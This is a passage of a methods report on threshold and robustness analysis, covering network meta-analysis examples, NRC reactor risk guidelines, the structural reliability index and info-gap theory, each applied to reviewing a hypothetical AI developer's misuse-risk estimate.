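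Their first example compares deaths under six clot-dissolving treatments in 14 studies, and treatment 3 ranks first. Treatment 6 appears in only one study, which compared it with treatment 3 and found almost no difference (a log odds ratio of 0.01). A change of 0.01 in treatment 6's favour, or about 1% in the odds of death, would put it first. Treatment 5 would rank first after a change of 0.06 in one study or 0.14 in another. All three changes are well within chance error. For seven of the studies, no believable error could change the recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues conclude that, leaving aside cost and side effects, doctors could reasonably be told to use any of treatments 3, 5 and 6.

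The thresholds also depend on how the analyst divides up the evidence. Several studies compare treatment 2 with treatment 1, and each has so little influence that an error in any one of them would hardly matter. But if all of them were off by 0.14 in the same direction, the recommendation would change. Testing only small pieces of evidence can therefore make a recommendation look more secure than it is.

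Caldwell and colleagues had warned that trials often share the same flaw, and Phillippo and colleagues give a way to test whether such a flaw would change the recommendation. When several results share one error, their influences on the recommended treatment's lead add up. If either of two results, on its own, would have to be wrong by 1 in the same direction for the same rival to overtake, a shared error of 0.5 is enough, and with ten such results 0.1 is enough. When the influences run in opposite directions, they partly cancel, and a shared flaw can be less dangerous than a flaw in one trial.

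Errors of different sizes can also combine to change a recommendation. One study compared three clot-dissolving treatments, so a flaw such as letting patients know which drug they got could distort both of the differences it measured. An error in one difference alone would have to reach 5.28, which is implausibly large, for treatment 5 to rank first. But if the other difference is also off by 0.14, an error of 0.02 in the first is enough.

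Phillippo and colleagues' larger example covers 41 treatments for social anxiety in 100 studies, with direct evidence on 84 pairs. The best treatment was group cognitive behavioural therapy combined with the antidepressant phenelzine. The smallest threshold is 0.46 standard deviations of the symptom scores, at which point cognitive therapy becomes the best treatment. Only five of the 84 thresholds are below 0.8, and no credible interval extends beyond its invariant interval. They also tested errors shared across trials. The recommendation would change if trials had overstated the benefit of every drug treatment by 0.67 standard deviations, or understated that of every psychological treatment by 0.66.

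Phillippo and colleagues think these shared errors are probably much larger than any plausible bias, because psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. But that convention describes the effects of treatments, not the errors of trials. It is some reassurance that the bias would have to be nearly as big as a large treatment effect to change the recommendation, but a record of how biased such trials have been would be stronger evidence.

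These calculations don't require the original trial data, only the estimated effects and a matrix of how their uncertainties are related. Analysts seldom publish the matrix, but it is easier to obtain on request than the data. When the true effect varies from trial to trial, the formula also treats the amount of variation as known, and Phillippo and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with other plausible amounts.

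### Which doubts could change the answer

*Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* (Kaczorowski, Donath and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 45 trials of exercise, education and psychological programmes, many of them delivered through apps or websites. It rated 29 of the trials at high risk of bias, mostly because patients knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms. The estimates and these ratings alone would give a reader reason to doubt the whole ranking of treatments. According to the threshold analysis, however, chance error in just one trial could change the top treatment for disability, and in two trials the top treatment for pain, so a sceptic has at most three trials to read closely. A change is a real possibility in the two pain trials, because their thresholds lie within the range of results that other trials reported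 and both have weaknesses in how they measured pain.

Kaczorowski and colleagues say that the threshold analysis supports the robustness of their findings, but they changed the result of only one trial at a time. In most of the trials, patients knew which treatment they were getting, and testing for that flaw means applying a shared error to those trials, as in the social anxiety example. The error might cancel out if it inflated every programme's effect equally, but not if patients expected more from a therapist than from an app.

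Threshold analysis can show that two identical recommendations differ in how easily the evidence could overturn them. Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard (2022), in *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, examined programmes to make homes safer for children under five. The most elaborate package, which combines education, free or low-cost equipment, fitting and a home inspection, ranked first both for getting families to have a stair gate and for getting them to store household products safely. None of the 12 stair-gate studies could change the recommendation, but 7 of the 15 safe-storage studies could.

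In one of those seven, 273 of the 482 households that received the full package stored products safely, compared with 261 of 469 that received a slightly smaller one. If about five fewer of the 482 had done so, the smaller package would have come first. The fragility index, a statistic for single trials, similarly counts the people whose results would have to change. The estimated chance that the full package is the best also distinguishes the two recommendations, at 97% for stair gates and 37% for storage. But it doesn't identify the seven studies, which a committee would need to know to decide which trial to repeat.

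The method can also support a recommendation that rests on poor trials. *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling* (Megnin-Viggars, Mavranezouli et al., 2026) updates the analysis behind the 2025 guideline from NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England. It rates the individual trials as low or very low quality, but its threshold analysis suggests that plausible errors in the evidence would not change the conclusions, which put group cognitive behavioural therapy first. The low ratings would justify more research, but given the threshold results, NICE need not wait for it before recommending a treatment.

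### When the other inputs are uncertain too

Analysts who calculate a threshold for price or disease incidence usually fix the other inputs at their means. Pieters and colleagues show that this gives wrong answers when inputs are correlated or when the model is nonlinear, meaning that equal changes in an input can have unequal effects on the result.

Correlation between inputs can change the switching factor, as the developer's chain from the first section shows. In that chain, a group has a 0.1 chance of getting past the safeguards and a 0.05 chance of then producing a weapon. Suppose these are averages over two equally likely cases, one in which the groups are unskilled and the chances are 0.02 and 0.01, and one in which they are skilled and the chances are 0.18 and 0.09. Multiplying the averages gives 0.005, but the average of the two products is 0.0082. The estimate for the whole chain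 is then 1.64 in 10,000 a year, and the switching factor for the number of attempts falls from 10 to 6.1. If the two chances were independent, multiplying their averages would have given the correct estimate.

Models of infectious disease are often nonlinear, because vaccinating a child also prevents infections in other people, and the number prevented depends on how many other people are immune. Running such a model on the average inputs doesn't give the average result, which is what matters for the decision.

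The remedy is to let the other inputs vary. For each of several values of the main input, a computer draws all the other inputs thousands of times from their plausible ranges and averages the net benefit of each option. The threshold is the value at which the option with the highest average changes. This two-level simulation is slow, so Pieters and colleagues ran it for only seven values of the main input, with 10,000 draws each. Their own method uses a single simulation in which every input varies. They plot each option's net benefit against the main input, fit a smooth curve for each option, and find where the curves cross. Once the single simulation was done, this took less than a second, compared with more than three minutes for the two-level simulation.

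The methods were tested on typhoid vaccination. One question was how likely typhoid patients in Uganda must be to need hospital care before vaccination is worthwhile, if the health ministry will pay $800 to prevent the loss of one year of healthy life. The options were no vaccination, vaccinating infants with a catch-up campaign for children up to age 5, and vaccinating infants with a catch-up campaign for children up to age 15.

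| Method | Catch-up to age 5 becomes best at | Catch-up to age 15 becomes best at |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs fixed at their means | never | 0.092 |
| Two-level simulation | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Fitted curves | 0.061 | 0.072 |

The mean estimate of the probability of hospital care is 0.061. If a ministry fixed the other inputs at their means, it would decide against vaccination and believe that hospital care had to be 1.5 times as likely before it should reconsider. When the other inputs vary, the smaller campaign is already about as good as no vaccination at the mean estimate, and it is slightly better in the two-level simulation. The ministry would therefore be wrong about both the decision and the safety margin.

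The error is more striking in Nicaragua, where Pieters and colleagues compared the larger campaign with no vaccination, valuing a healthy year at $1,000. They varied the share of hospitalised patients who die, which has a mean estimate of 0.059. With the other inputs at their means, vaccination becomes worthwhile at 0.062, above that estimate, so the ministry should not vaccinate. But the threshold is 0.040 in the simulation and 0.036 on the fitted curves, both below the estimate, so the ministry should vaccinate.

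Thresholds are uncertain too. Pieters and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by resampling the simulation 1,000 times and recalculating the threshold each time. For hospital care in Uganda, the threshold for the smaller campaign has a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.064. The fitted curves also produce a threshold of 0.033 years for the length of the illness, which barely affects the decision. But the interval for this threshold covers almost every plausible length, and only 98 of the 1,000 resamples produced the same number of thresholds as the original. Pieters and colleagues advise against interpreting thresholds like this one.

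## How nuclear regulators compare reactor risk estimates with numerical guidelines

Health agencies can choose whether to run a threshold analysis, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, routinely expects something similar from plant owners. An owner who wants to change the terms of a licence, for example to keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs, can support the request with an estimate of the added risk. The NRC compares the estimate with published numerical guidelines. It also expects the owner to look for reasonable assumptions that would make the estimate worse and to show the results under those assumptions.

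### The numbers

The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how accidents could happen at a particular plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside electricity, and work out which equipment failures and operator mistakes would have to follow each one to damage the reactor's fuel. The model multiplies the probabilities in each combination, as in the developer's chain in the first section, and adds up a very large number of these products.

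Core damage frequency is the total expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Large early release frequency counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave. Under the NRC's safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. The NRC uses core damage frequency as a proxy for a neighbour's risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and large early release frequency as a proxy for the risk of dying soon after one.

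The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, sorts proposed changes into three regions, with all figures given per reactor per year.

| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total |
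| II | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for early release |
| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A plant above the 1 in 10,000 figure does not have to shut down. If its total appears to be considerably higher, the NRC wants the owner to focus on lowering the risk instead of asking to raise it. The NRC could have allowed larger increases and still met its legal duty to ensure adequate protection of the public. It built some margin into the guidelines because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up, even in a mature industry.

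The NRC describes the lines between the regions as "intentionally blurry" because the models are too approximate to separate an increase of 0.9 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million, and because the agency wants to keep its discretion. An owner whose result is in Region I can argue that the NRC should treat it as Region II, perhaps because the model overstates some risk or omits a benefit. The owner then also has to check for harms the model omits, such as extra work for operators. The NRC weighs the estimate alongside other considerations, including whether the plant keeps independent layers of protection and whether the owner will monitor the effects of the change.

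Some programmes allow reactor owners to approve certain changes themselves, and in these programmes the guidelines are strict limits. If the risk estimate exceeds a guideline, the owner cannot approve the change and has to take it to the NRC. When limits are only approximate, someone other than the applicant needs to decide the borderline cases.

### Why the comparison uses the mean

The main practical reason for comparing the mean risk estimate with the guidelines is that the Commission meant its safety goals, from which the guidelines derive, to be compared with mean values. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) add in the NRC's handbook, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, that the mean reflects the whole range of uncertainty, whereas the median is just the middle value. They cite the finding in a 1997 NRC staff paper that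 the mean lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the distribution in typical reactor models.

The mean is therefore a moderately cautious choice. If the distribution is lognormal, a skewed shape common in risk analysis, a mean at the 70th percentile is 1.7 times the median, and a mean at the 80th percentile is 4.1 times the median. If a plant's mean equals a guideline, there is still a 20% to 30% chance, according to the plant's own model, that the true frequency is higher. The 90th-percentile rule proposed in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* would be stricter. For these distributions the 90th percentile is slightly more than twice the mean, so the mean could be no more than about half the guideline.

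Multiplying the means of correlated inputs can understate the mean of the result, as it did for the skilled and unskilled attackers in the previous section. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system with two parallel valves that fails only if neither valve opens. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, and multiplying the two means gives 2.3 in a million. But the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same records, so if the records make one valve look too reliable, they do the same for the other. The analyst therefore has to treat the two probabilities as the same unknown number and take the mean of its square, which is 6.0 in a million.

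The result is 2.7 times higher, although the valves are no worse. Owners normally have to account for this correlation unless they can show that it would not affect the decision.

### What the mean leaves out

The mean accounts for parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails to start. Analysts include this uncertainty by running a Monte Carlo simulation.

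Model uncertainty is doubt about how to represent some part of the plant. Experts may disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave when they lose cooling, or about whether a system needs one working pump or two. Analysts could assign each competing model a probability and average over them, but they usually choose one and treat it as correct. The mean then does not reflect the disagreement, so the plant's owner has to test the alternatives separately.

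Reactor owners don't have to test alternatives to what the NRC calls a consensus model. Such a model has a published, peer-reviewed basis, the relevant experts have widely adopted it, and the NRC has accepted it for the purpose. One example is the standard assumption that accident-starting events occur at random at a steady rate. The estimate in the second section of how often bombers might attack planes uses the same assumption.

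Completeness uncertainty comes from risks that the model leaves out. When an owner knows about a gap, such as a plant model without earthquakes, it can extend the model, estimate an upper bound for the missing risk, or change the request so that the gap doesn't matter. If the model omits fires, for instance, the request can exclude any equipment that protects against them. These methods don't work for failures that no one has thought of, so the NRC relies on layers of protection, engineering margins and monitoring for those. The closer the calculated result is to a guideline, the stronger the evidence has to be that the risk from known gaps is small.

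### How owners identify key assumptions

An assumption is "key" if replacing it could change the result enough to affect the decision. Drouin and colleagues start with a crude test that doesn't require knowing how likely the alternative assumption is. The analyst takes one event in the model, such as an operator failing to open a valve, sets its probability to 1 and recalculates the core damage frequency. The new frequency divided by the original is the event's risk achievement worth.

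In their example, a plant has a core damage frequency of 3.0 in 100,000, and the maximum acceptable figure for the request is 5.0 in 100,000. The largest risk achievement worth that can never cause a problem is

5.0 ÷ 3.0 = 1.7.

If an event's worth is 1.7 or less, the total stays within the limit even if the event is certain to happen, so the owner doesn't need to defend its probability. If the worth is higher, the assumption behind the event is potentially key.

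The developer's four-step chain illustrates this test. Its estimate is a tenth of the line, so the limit is 10. In a pure product, setting an input to 1 divides the result by that input's original value, so the worth is 5 for the chance of an attempt, 10 for getting past the safeguards, 20 for producing a weapon and 10 for large-scale harm. Only production exceeds the limit, and it was also the only input whose plausible range contained its switching value. The crude test identified production without using the ranges, but only because the other inputs were too large to rise more than tenfold. With smaller central estimates, all four would have failed the test, and the reviewer would have needed the ranges to distinguish them.

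For potentially key assumptions, the analyst finds the probability at which the total reaches the limit. Drouin and colleagues call this the "transitional" probability, and it is a switching value. Suppose an event in their example plant has a probability of 0.01 and a worth of 4. Raising that probability to 1 would add 9 in 100,000 to the total, which is only 2 in 100,000 below the limit. The total therefore reaches the limit 2/9 of the way from 0.01 to 1, at a probability of about 0.23.

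The analyst then asks whether any credible model or data would give the event a probability of 0.23. If so, the assumption is key. If nothing credible comes close, the owner can explain why and need not analyze the assumption further. Analysts often multiply an input by 2, 5 or 10 to see how the estimate changes, but Drouin and colleagues accept such a factor only if the analyst can justify it from an understanding of the problem.

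Some assumptions affect several events at once. A method for estimating human error may supply dozens of probabilities, and the analyst has to set all of them to 1 together, because adding the worths of the separate events does not give their joint effect. Assumptions about different things can also reinforce each other. Many emergency diesel generators need battery power to start, so if the batteries run down sooner than expected, operators have less time to restart a failed generator. Testing battery life and operator performance separately would understate the risk.

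Cautious assumptions can also mislead. If the fire model exaggerates fire risk, equipment that matters in other accidents will account for too small a share of the estimated total and will rank too low in importance.

### A longer repair time

Drouin and colleagues describe a hypothetical request by the owner of a boiling-water reactor to keep a heat-removal system out of service for up to seven days instead of three, so that staff can do routine maintenance while the plant is running. They give no risk figures, so the figures below are invented, except that the plant has the same core damage frequency as before, 3.0 in 100,000.

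Suppose the plant needs this system 0.007 times a year, and the system fails one time in a hundred. If it fails or is out for repair, operators have to start a backup by hand, and they have a 0.01 chance of failing. While the system is out, this route to core damage has a frequency of 0.007 × 0.01, or 70 in a million a year, compared with 0.7 in a million when it is available. If the owner uses the extra four days once a year, the average increase is

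(70 − 0.7) × 4 ÷ 365 = 0.76 in a million.

That is in Region III, where the NRC would consider the request without a calculation of the plant's total.

The 0.01 chance of operator error is an obvious candidate for a key assumption, because experts disagree about how to model human performance. Setting it to 1 makes the increase 76 in a million, far into Region I, so the owner has to look more closely. The increase is proportional to the chance of operator error, reaching 1 in a million at 0.013 and Region I at 0.13.

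| Operators' chance of failing | Increase in core damage frequency | Plant's total | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 in a million | 3.0 in 100,000 | III |
| 0.03 | 2.3 in a million | 3.1 in 100,000 | II |
| 0.13 | 9.9 in a million | 3.8 in 100,000 | II, at the edge of I |
| 1 | 76 in a million | 9.9 in 100,000 | I |

If another respectable method of estimating human error gives 0.03, the assumption is key, because that value moves the request from Region III to Region II. The NRC could still approve the request, but it would now have to consider the plant's total, which the owner must show is below 1 in 10,000. The total is below that limit by a factor of about three. The owner would also have to provide a more detailed analysis.

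The owner also has several ways to reduce the doubt. It could ask for four days instead of seven, which would reduce the increase to 0.6 in a million even with the higher error rate. It could replace the general-purpose estimate with a better one based on a detailed study of the manual task. It could promise a compensating measure, such as stationing an extra operator next to the backup during repairs. Drouin and colleagues warn that such a measure has to match the accident. A person watching for fires can help with a fire that grows slowly, but not with a violent electrical fault.

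In the version that Drouin and colleagues describe, the first results suggested that the request might exceed the guidelines. The results met the guidelines after the analysts removed some demonstrable exaggerations from the fire model and added compensating measures. When the analysts tested the key assumptions, some results challenged the guidelines again, so they identified further measures. The NRC made no decision because the request is hypothetical.

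The order of events in this example shows why the NRC asks for alternatives that would push a result "toward unacceptability". An owner whose estimate is too high has a strong reason to look for places where the model overstates risk, and correcting them makes the model more accurate. But an owner whose estimate is comfortably low has no such reason to look for understatements. Unless the regulator requires that search, corrections will tend to lower the estimate.

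When NRC staff review a request, they generally accept a qualitative explanation of why the uncertainties don't matter if the results are well below the guidelines. They expect more justification when the results approach or exceed the guidelines, and they question the plant's owner in meetings and in writing before deciding.

The NRC has been reforming its rules since 2025, but the handbook's procedure appears unchanged. In August 2026 the handbook's download page, the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, still listed the 2017 revision as the latest. The page does not cover Regulatory Guide 1.174, so a plant owner would need to check whether the 2018 figures above are still in force.

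### What an AI reviewer could borrow

A reviewer of AI risk claims could adopt much of the NRC's procedure without having as much data as there is for reactors. The NRC publishes its numerical guidelines in advance, states which average it compares with them, and makes the applicant responsible for finding the assumptions that could reverse the result. Under this approach, the organisation in the first section that accepted an AI system with a risk score of 0.18 would also have to identify which of its assumptions could raise the score to the threshold of 0.25. For each one, it would have to explain either why no credible alternative assumption would raise the score that far or how it would reduce the risk if one did.

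Matching the depth of the review to the distance from the line is riskier to copy for AI. It saves effort when low estimates are trustworthy. The NRC has some assurance that they are, because plant models follow the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) or an earlier edition, and the standard requires peer review. ASME, an American engineering society, publishes it jointly with the American Nuclear Society. AI risk models have no agreed standard of this kind. If a developer's estimate were far too low, by mistake or on purpose, it would get the lightest review even though it needed the most checking.

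The NRC considers an alternative assumption reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a basis as the assumption it would replace. Reactor engineers can apply that test to assumptions about a pump seal. Experts on AI-assisted attacks agree on so little that hardly any alternative would be broadly accepted, so the developer's own assumptions would stand by default. The handbook also has a looser definition, which requires only that relevant experts have proposed the assumption and that it has a sound technical basis. This would work better for AI, although reviewers would have many more alternatives to test.

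Most inputs to a reactor risk estimate are failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, which operators have recorded for decades, but Drouin and colleagues note that many of the events are rare enough to leave considerable uncertainty. The hazards that the NRC lists as typical include equipment failures, fires, floods and earthquakes, which do not look for ways around the safeguards as an attacker would. Software is difficult even for reactor analysts, and Drouin and colleagues give digital control systems as an example of equipment whose ways of failing are not fully understood.

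A closer comparison for AI is a reactor that has not been built. Its designers have no operating records, staff to interview or finished building to inspect, and for some components they must rely on data from other industries or on expert judgement. Drouin and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be greater than for existing plants. They ask designers to record and justify each assumption that stands in for missing data, and to check it when the information becomes available. They warn applicants that the regulator will hold them to those assumptions as the design develops, so any later change means updating the risk estimate.

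## Measuring distance from the line when several inputs are wrong at once

Testing the inputs of the developer's four-step chain one at a time can understate the risk, as it can with a reactor's batteries and operators. The estimate is a tenth of the tolerance line, so if only one input is wrong, it would have to be ten times too low for the corrected estimate to reach the line.

In joint switching, several inputs are wrong at once, each by less than its own switching factor, and together they move the estimate across the line. If two inputs are too low, each needs to be off by a factor of only 3.16, the square root of 10. With three inputs the factor is 2.15, and with all four it is 1.78, the fourth root of 10. In the chain, the four-input case means a 0.36 chance of an attempt, a 0.18 chance of getting past the safeguards, a 0.089 chance of producing a weapon and a 0.18 chance of large-scale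 harm. Each value is inside the plausible range that the first section assumed for it. Even the chance of an attempt, which could never change the decision alone, contributes as much as the others.

Many other combinations also reach the line, such as one input five times too low and another twice too low. To say how close the estimate is to the line, a reviewer has to choose which combination to measure to.

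### The reliability index

Structural engineers face the same problem, because a part breaks when the load on it exceeds its strength, and many combinations of heavier load and lower strength will do that. They call the set of combinations at which load equals strength the limit-state surface. For the chain, this surface is every set of four inputs whose product is 1 in 1,000.

Early methods measured the distance from failure with an index, the average safety margin divided by its standard deviation, but its value depends on how the margin is written. In an example from Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* (2026), strength averages 60 with a standard deviation of 9, and load averages 19.56 with a standard deviation of 5.87. Strength minus load then averages 40.44 with a standard deviation of 10.74, so the index is 3.76. An engineer could equally well write the margin as the logarithm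 of strength divided by load, and the usual approximation then gives 3.34. Treating the margin as normally distributed in each case gives failure probabilities of 0.8 and 4.2 in 10,000. Ditlevsen and Madsen's *Structural Reliability Methods* (2005) shows that cubing the formula for the margin cuts the index to a third, although the part still fails under the same conditions.

Hasofer and Lind removed this dependence on the formula in *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (1974). Their method rescales every input to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The reliability index, β, is then the distance from the origin to the nearest point on the limit-state surface. Writing the margin differently does not change β, because it does not move the surface.

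The nearest point is called the design point. If the rescaled inputs are independent and normally distributed, combinations become less likely the further they are from zero, so the design point is the most likely combination of errors that reaches the line. The chance of failure is then approximately Φ(−β), where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The formula is exact when the surface is flat.

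The surface is flat for products if the inputs are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet (2011), in *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation*, derive the exact index for a column that buckles under too much weight. In this report's terms, for a risk estimate that is a product of independent lognormal inputs, it is

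β = ln(T ÷ M) ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where T is the tolerance line, M is the product of the inputs' medians, and each s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of one input. An input that enters more than once has more weight. The column's strength depends on the cube of its thickness, so the s² for thickness counts nine times.

For Broccardo and Royset's part, the median strength is 59.3 and the median load is 18.8, with s equal to 0.149 and 0.293. The index is 3.49 and the chance of failure is about 2.4 in 10,000, which agrees with their figure. At the design point, load and strength are both about 47, so the load is 2.5 times its median and the strength is 21% below its median. A table of one-input switching values would instead list a load 3.15 times its median, or a strength 68% below its median. The part could fail in either of those ways, but it is much less likely to.

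### The index for the chain

Suppose the developer's four central estimates are medians, and that each true value has a 90% chance of being between a fifth of its median and five times its median. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so s = ln 5 ÷ 1.645 = 0.978 for every input. Then

β = ln 10 ÷ √(4 × 0.978²) = 2.303 ÷ 1.957 = 1.18,

and the chance of crossing is Φ(−1.18), or about 12%. Because the four ranges are equally wide, the design point has every input 1.78 times too low.

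The mean risk is higher than the median, because a lognormal quantity can be far above its median but never below zero. The mean is the median multiplied by e raised to half the sum of the s² terms, a factor of 6.8 here. The mean risk is therefore 6.8 in 10,000, still below the line of 10 in 10,000. The 90th percentile is above the line, at 12 in 10,000. The same chain passes by a factor of 10 if the rule compares the median with the line and by a factor of 1.5 if it uses the mean, but fails if it uses the 90th percentile, like the rule proposed for biological risk in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The median would have to be 25 times below the line for the chance of crossing to be only 5%.

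The width of the ranges also has a switching value. If each range extended a factor of 5.8 either side of its median instead of 5, the mean would reach the line with every median unchanged. A developer who is slightly overconfident about all four inputs could therefore wrongly pass a test based on the mean, even if every median is right.

Inputs seldom have equally wide ranges, so the next table uses the widths of the plausible ranges from the first section, treating those ranges as 90% ranges and the central estimates as medians.

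| Step | Central estimate | Value at the design point | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group attempts an attack | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| It gets past the safeguards | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| It produces a weapon | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| The harm reaches the line's scale | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

The index is now 1.35 and the chance of crossing the line is 8.9%. The largest error is in production, because its range is the widest. But if the other steps are also slightly worse than the developer thinks, production only has to reach 0.17, rather than its one-input switching value of 0.5. A reviewer who found no evidence that production could be as high as 0.5 and stopped there would miss the most likely way for the claim to be false.

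The chance of crossing the line does not show how far beyond it the risk could be. Broccardo and Royset criticize the reliability index for this reason, since two structures with equal chances of failure can differ greatly in how badly they fail. They propose also reporting the expected state of the structure once it has failed. In the chain with equal ranges, the 12% of cases above the line have an average risk of about four times the line and account for more than three quarters of the mean risk across all cases.

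### Probabilities cannot exceed 1

Lognormal inputs make the calculation easy but allow probabilities above 1. The chance of an attempt has a median of 0.2 and a range of five times either way, from 0.04 to 1, and one draw in twenty is above 1. Counting every such draw as exactly 1 lowers the chance of crossing the line in the chain with equal ranges from 12% to about 11%, and the mean from 6.8 to 5.8 in 10,000. The correction is small because the medians are small, but it would be large for a chain with inputs like 0.5 or 0.7, which are already close to 1.

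An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing distributions whose values never exceed 1, such as a normal distribution for the log odds. The limit-state surface is then curved, so Φ(−β) is an approximation, and its accuracy varies from case to case. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) includes a problem for which it gives a failure probability of 0.307%, against 0.287% from ten million random draws. But Dubourg and colleagues found that for one short column designed with the approximation, simulation gave an index of 3.19 rather than 3.38, so failure was about twice as likely as the approximation implied. With only four inputs, a reviewer can run the simulation instead.

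The search for the design point can also settle on the wrong one. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes a system that fails if either of two components does, one at a distance of 5 and the other at 4. With the failure condition written in a particular way, subset simulation, a method that moves towards failure in steps, settled on the component at 5. Its estimate was 2.87 in 10 million, about 110 times below the true probability. For AI risk, the path to an attack by someone who stole the model could be nearer the line than the path on which the developer started searching.

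Breitung argues in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that engineers should put more effort into finding the combinations that cause failure and less into calculating precise probabilities, because the models are too uncertain to support precision. This seems right for AI too. In the chain, the 8.9% figure depends on invented ranges and a distribution chosen for convenience, but production would still be the input to check under many other choices of both.

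### Errors with a common cause

So far the errors have been independent, but estimates of different steps often come from the same people. Suppose one panel of experts supplied all four of the developer's figures, and the panel may overestimate how hard such attacks are. If that shared bias accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of each error, the logarithms of any two errors have a correlation of 0.5.

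Ditlevsen and Madsen include correlation in the index by measuring distance with the covariance matrix, a table of how the inputs vary together. Combinations in which the errors move together as expected are then closer. For four inputs with the same s and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the denominator of the formula becomes

√(4s² × (1 + 3ρ)).

The final column of the table counts any input above 1 as exactly 1, and the other columns use the formula as it stands.

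| Correlation | Index | Chance of crossing | Mean risk | Mean risk, no input above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 12% | 6.8 in 10,000 | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 15% | 12 in 10,000 | 9.3 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 23% | 120 in 10,000 | 43 in 10,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of crossing roughly doubles, but the mean rises from safely below the line to more than four times the line, even with the inputs capped. The mean reaches the line at a correlation of 0.07, or about 0.12 with the cap. The median is 1 in 10,000 in every row, so the one-input switching factors calculated from it are still 10. The design point is still all four inputs being 1.78 times too low, but that combination is now more likely.

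In this model, the chance of crossing the line cannot exceed 50% as long as the median is below it, no matter how wide the input ranges are or how strongly the inputs are correlated. A developer who knows almost nothing about any input would report a chance of nearly 50% and a very high mean.

Correlation between input errors can lengthen the distance to the line as well as shorten it. Lecture notes by Song, who teaches structural engineering at Seoul National University, give the reliability index for two lognormal variables, strength and load. A positive correlation lengthens the distance in that case, because a part that carries more load than expected also tends to be stronger than expected. In a chain of harmful steps, however, errors in the same direction multiply together. A reviewer therefore has to ask how each shared cause would change every input it affects. For example, better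 tests of a model might show that users get past its safeguards more easily than assumed and that its answers are less useful for making weapons, and those errors would partly cancel out.

The strength of the correlation will usually be a matter of judgement, but a reviewer can at least ask which inputs come from the same panel, test or dataset, as the two valves in the NRC's handbook shared failure records.

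### Info-gap and the dispute over it

The reliability index requires a spread for each input, and a developer may have no sound basis for choosing one. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method for such cases from his work on mechanical reliability. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the main question is how wrong the data and models can be while a decision still gives an adequate result.

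The analyst starts from the best estimate and considers all values within some distance of it, without saying which are more likely. The decision's robustness is the largest distance at which every value still gives an acceptable result. For the four-step chain, if each input may be wrong by up to the same factor in either direction, the robustness is 1.78, the same as the joint switching factor.

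Ben-Haim recommends choosing the option that meets the requirement with the greatest robustness, which may not be the option with the best estimate. Suppose the developer could use older safeguards that attackers get past 15% of the time instead of 10%, and is certain of the 15% figure because those safeguards have been in use so long. The estimate rises to 1.5 in 10,000. Only three inputs are now uncertain, so all three could be 1.88 times too low at once before the estimate reaches the line, compared with 1.78 times for the uncertain inputs with the new safeguards. The older safeguards are more robust, although their estimated risk is 50% higher. With a stricter line of 3 in 10,000, the new safeguards are more robust, at 1.32 compared with 1.26.

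Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has argued since 2006 that info-gap decision theory cannot do what its supporters claim. In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, he shows that Ben-Haim's measure is equivalent to the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a value can move before a condition fails. It is also a simple case of Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst outcome. He mainly objects that the measure is local. The analyst searches outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so the result depends on a starting point that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty.

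If the most pessimistic of the five experts in the first section was right, the chance of producing a weapon is 0.6 and the risk is 12 in 10,000, which is above the line. The search stops when the inputs are 1.78 times too low, so it does not reach the case where this estimate is 12 times too low. A second developer with the same four estimates would also get 1.78, even if years of data behind each estimate made that developer's claim much more secure.

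Ben-Haim replies that he is not looking for the worst case. Uncertainty often has no known limit, so the worst possible case may be unboundedly bad, and planning for it may mean rejecting every option. Even in the chain, setting all four inputs to the top of their plausible ranges gives a risk 36 times the line. Supporters add that the estimate, however poor, is the best one available, so it is useful to know how wrong it could be without changing the decision.

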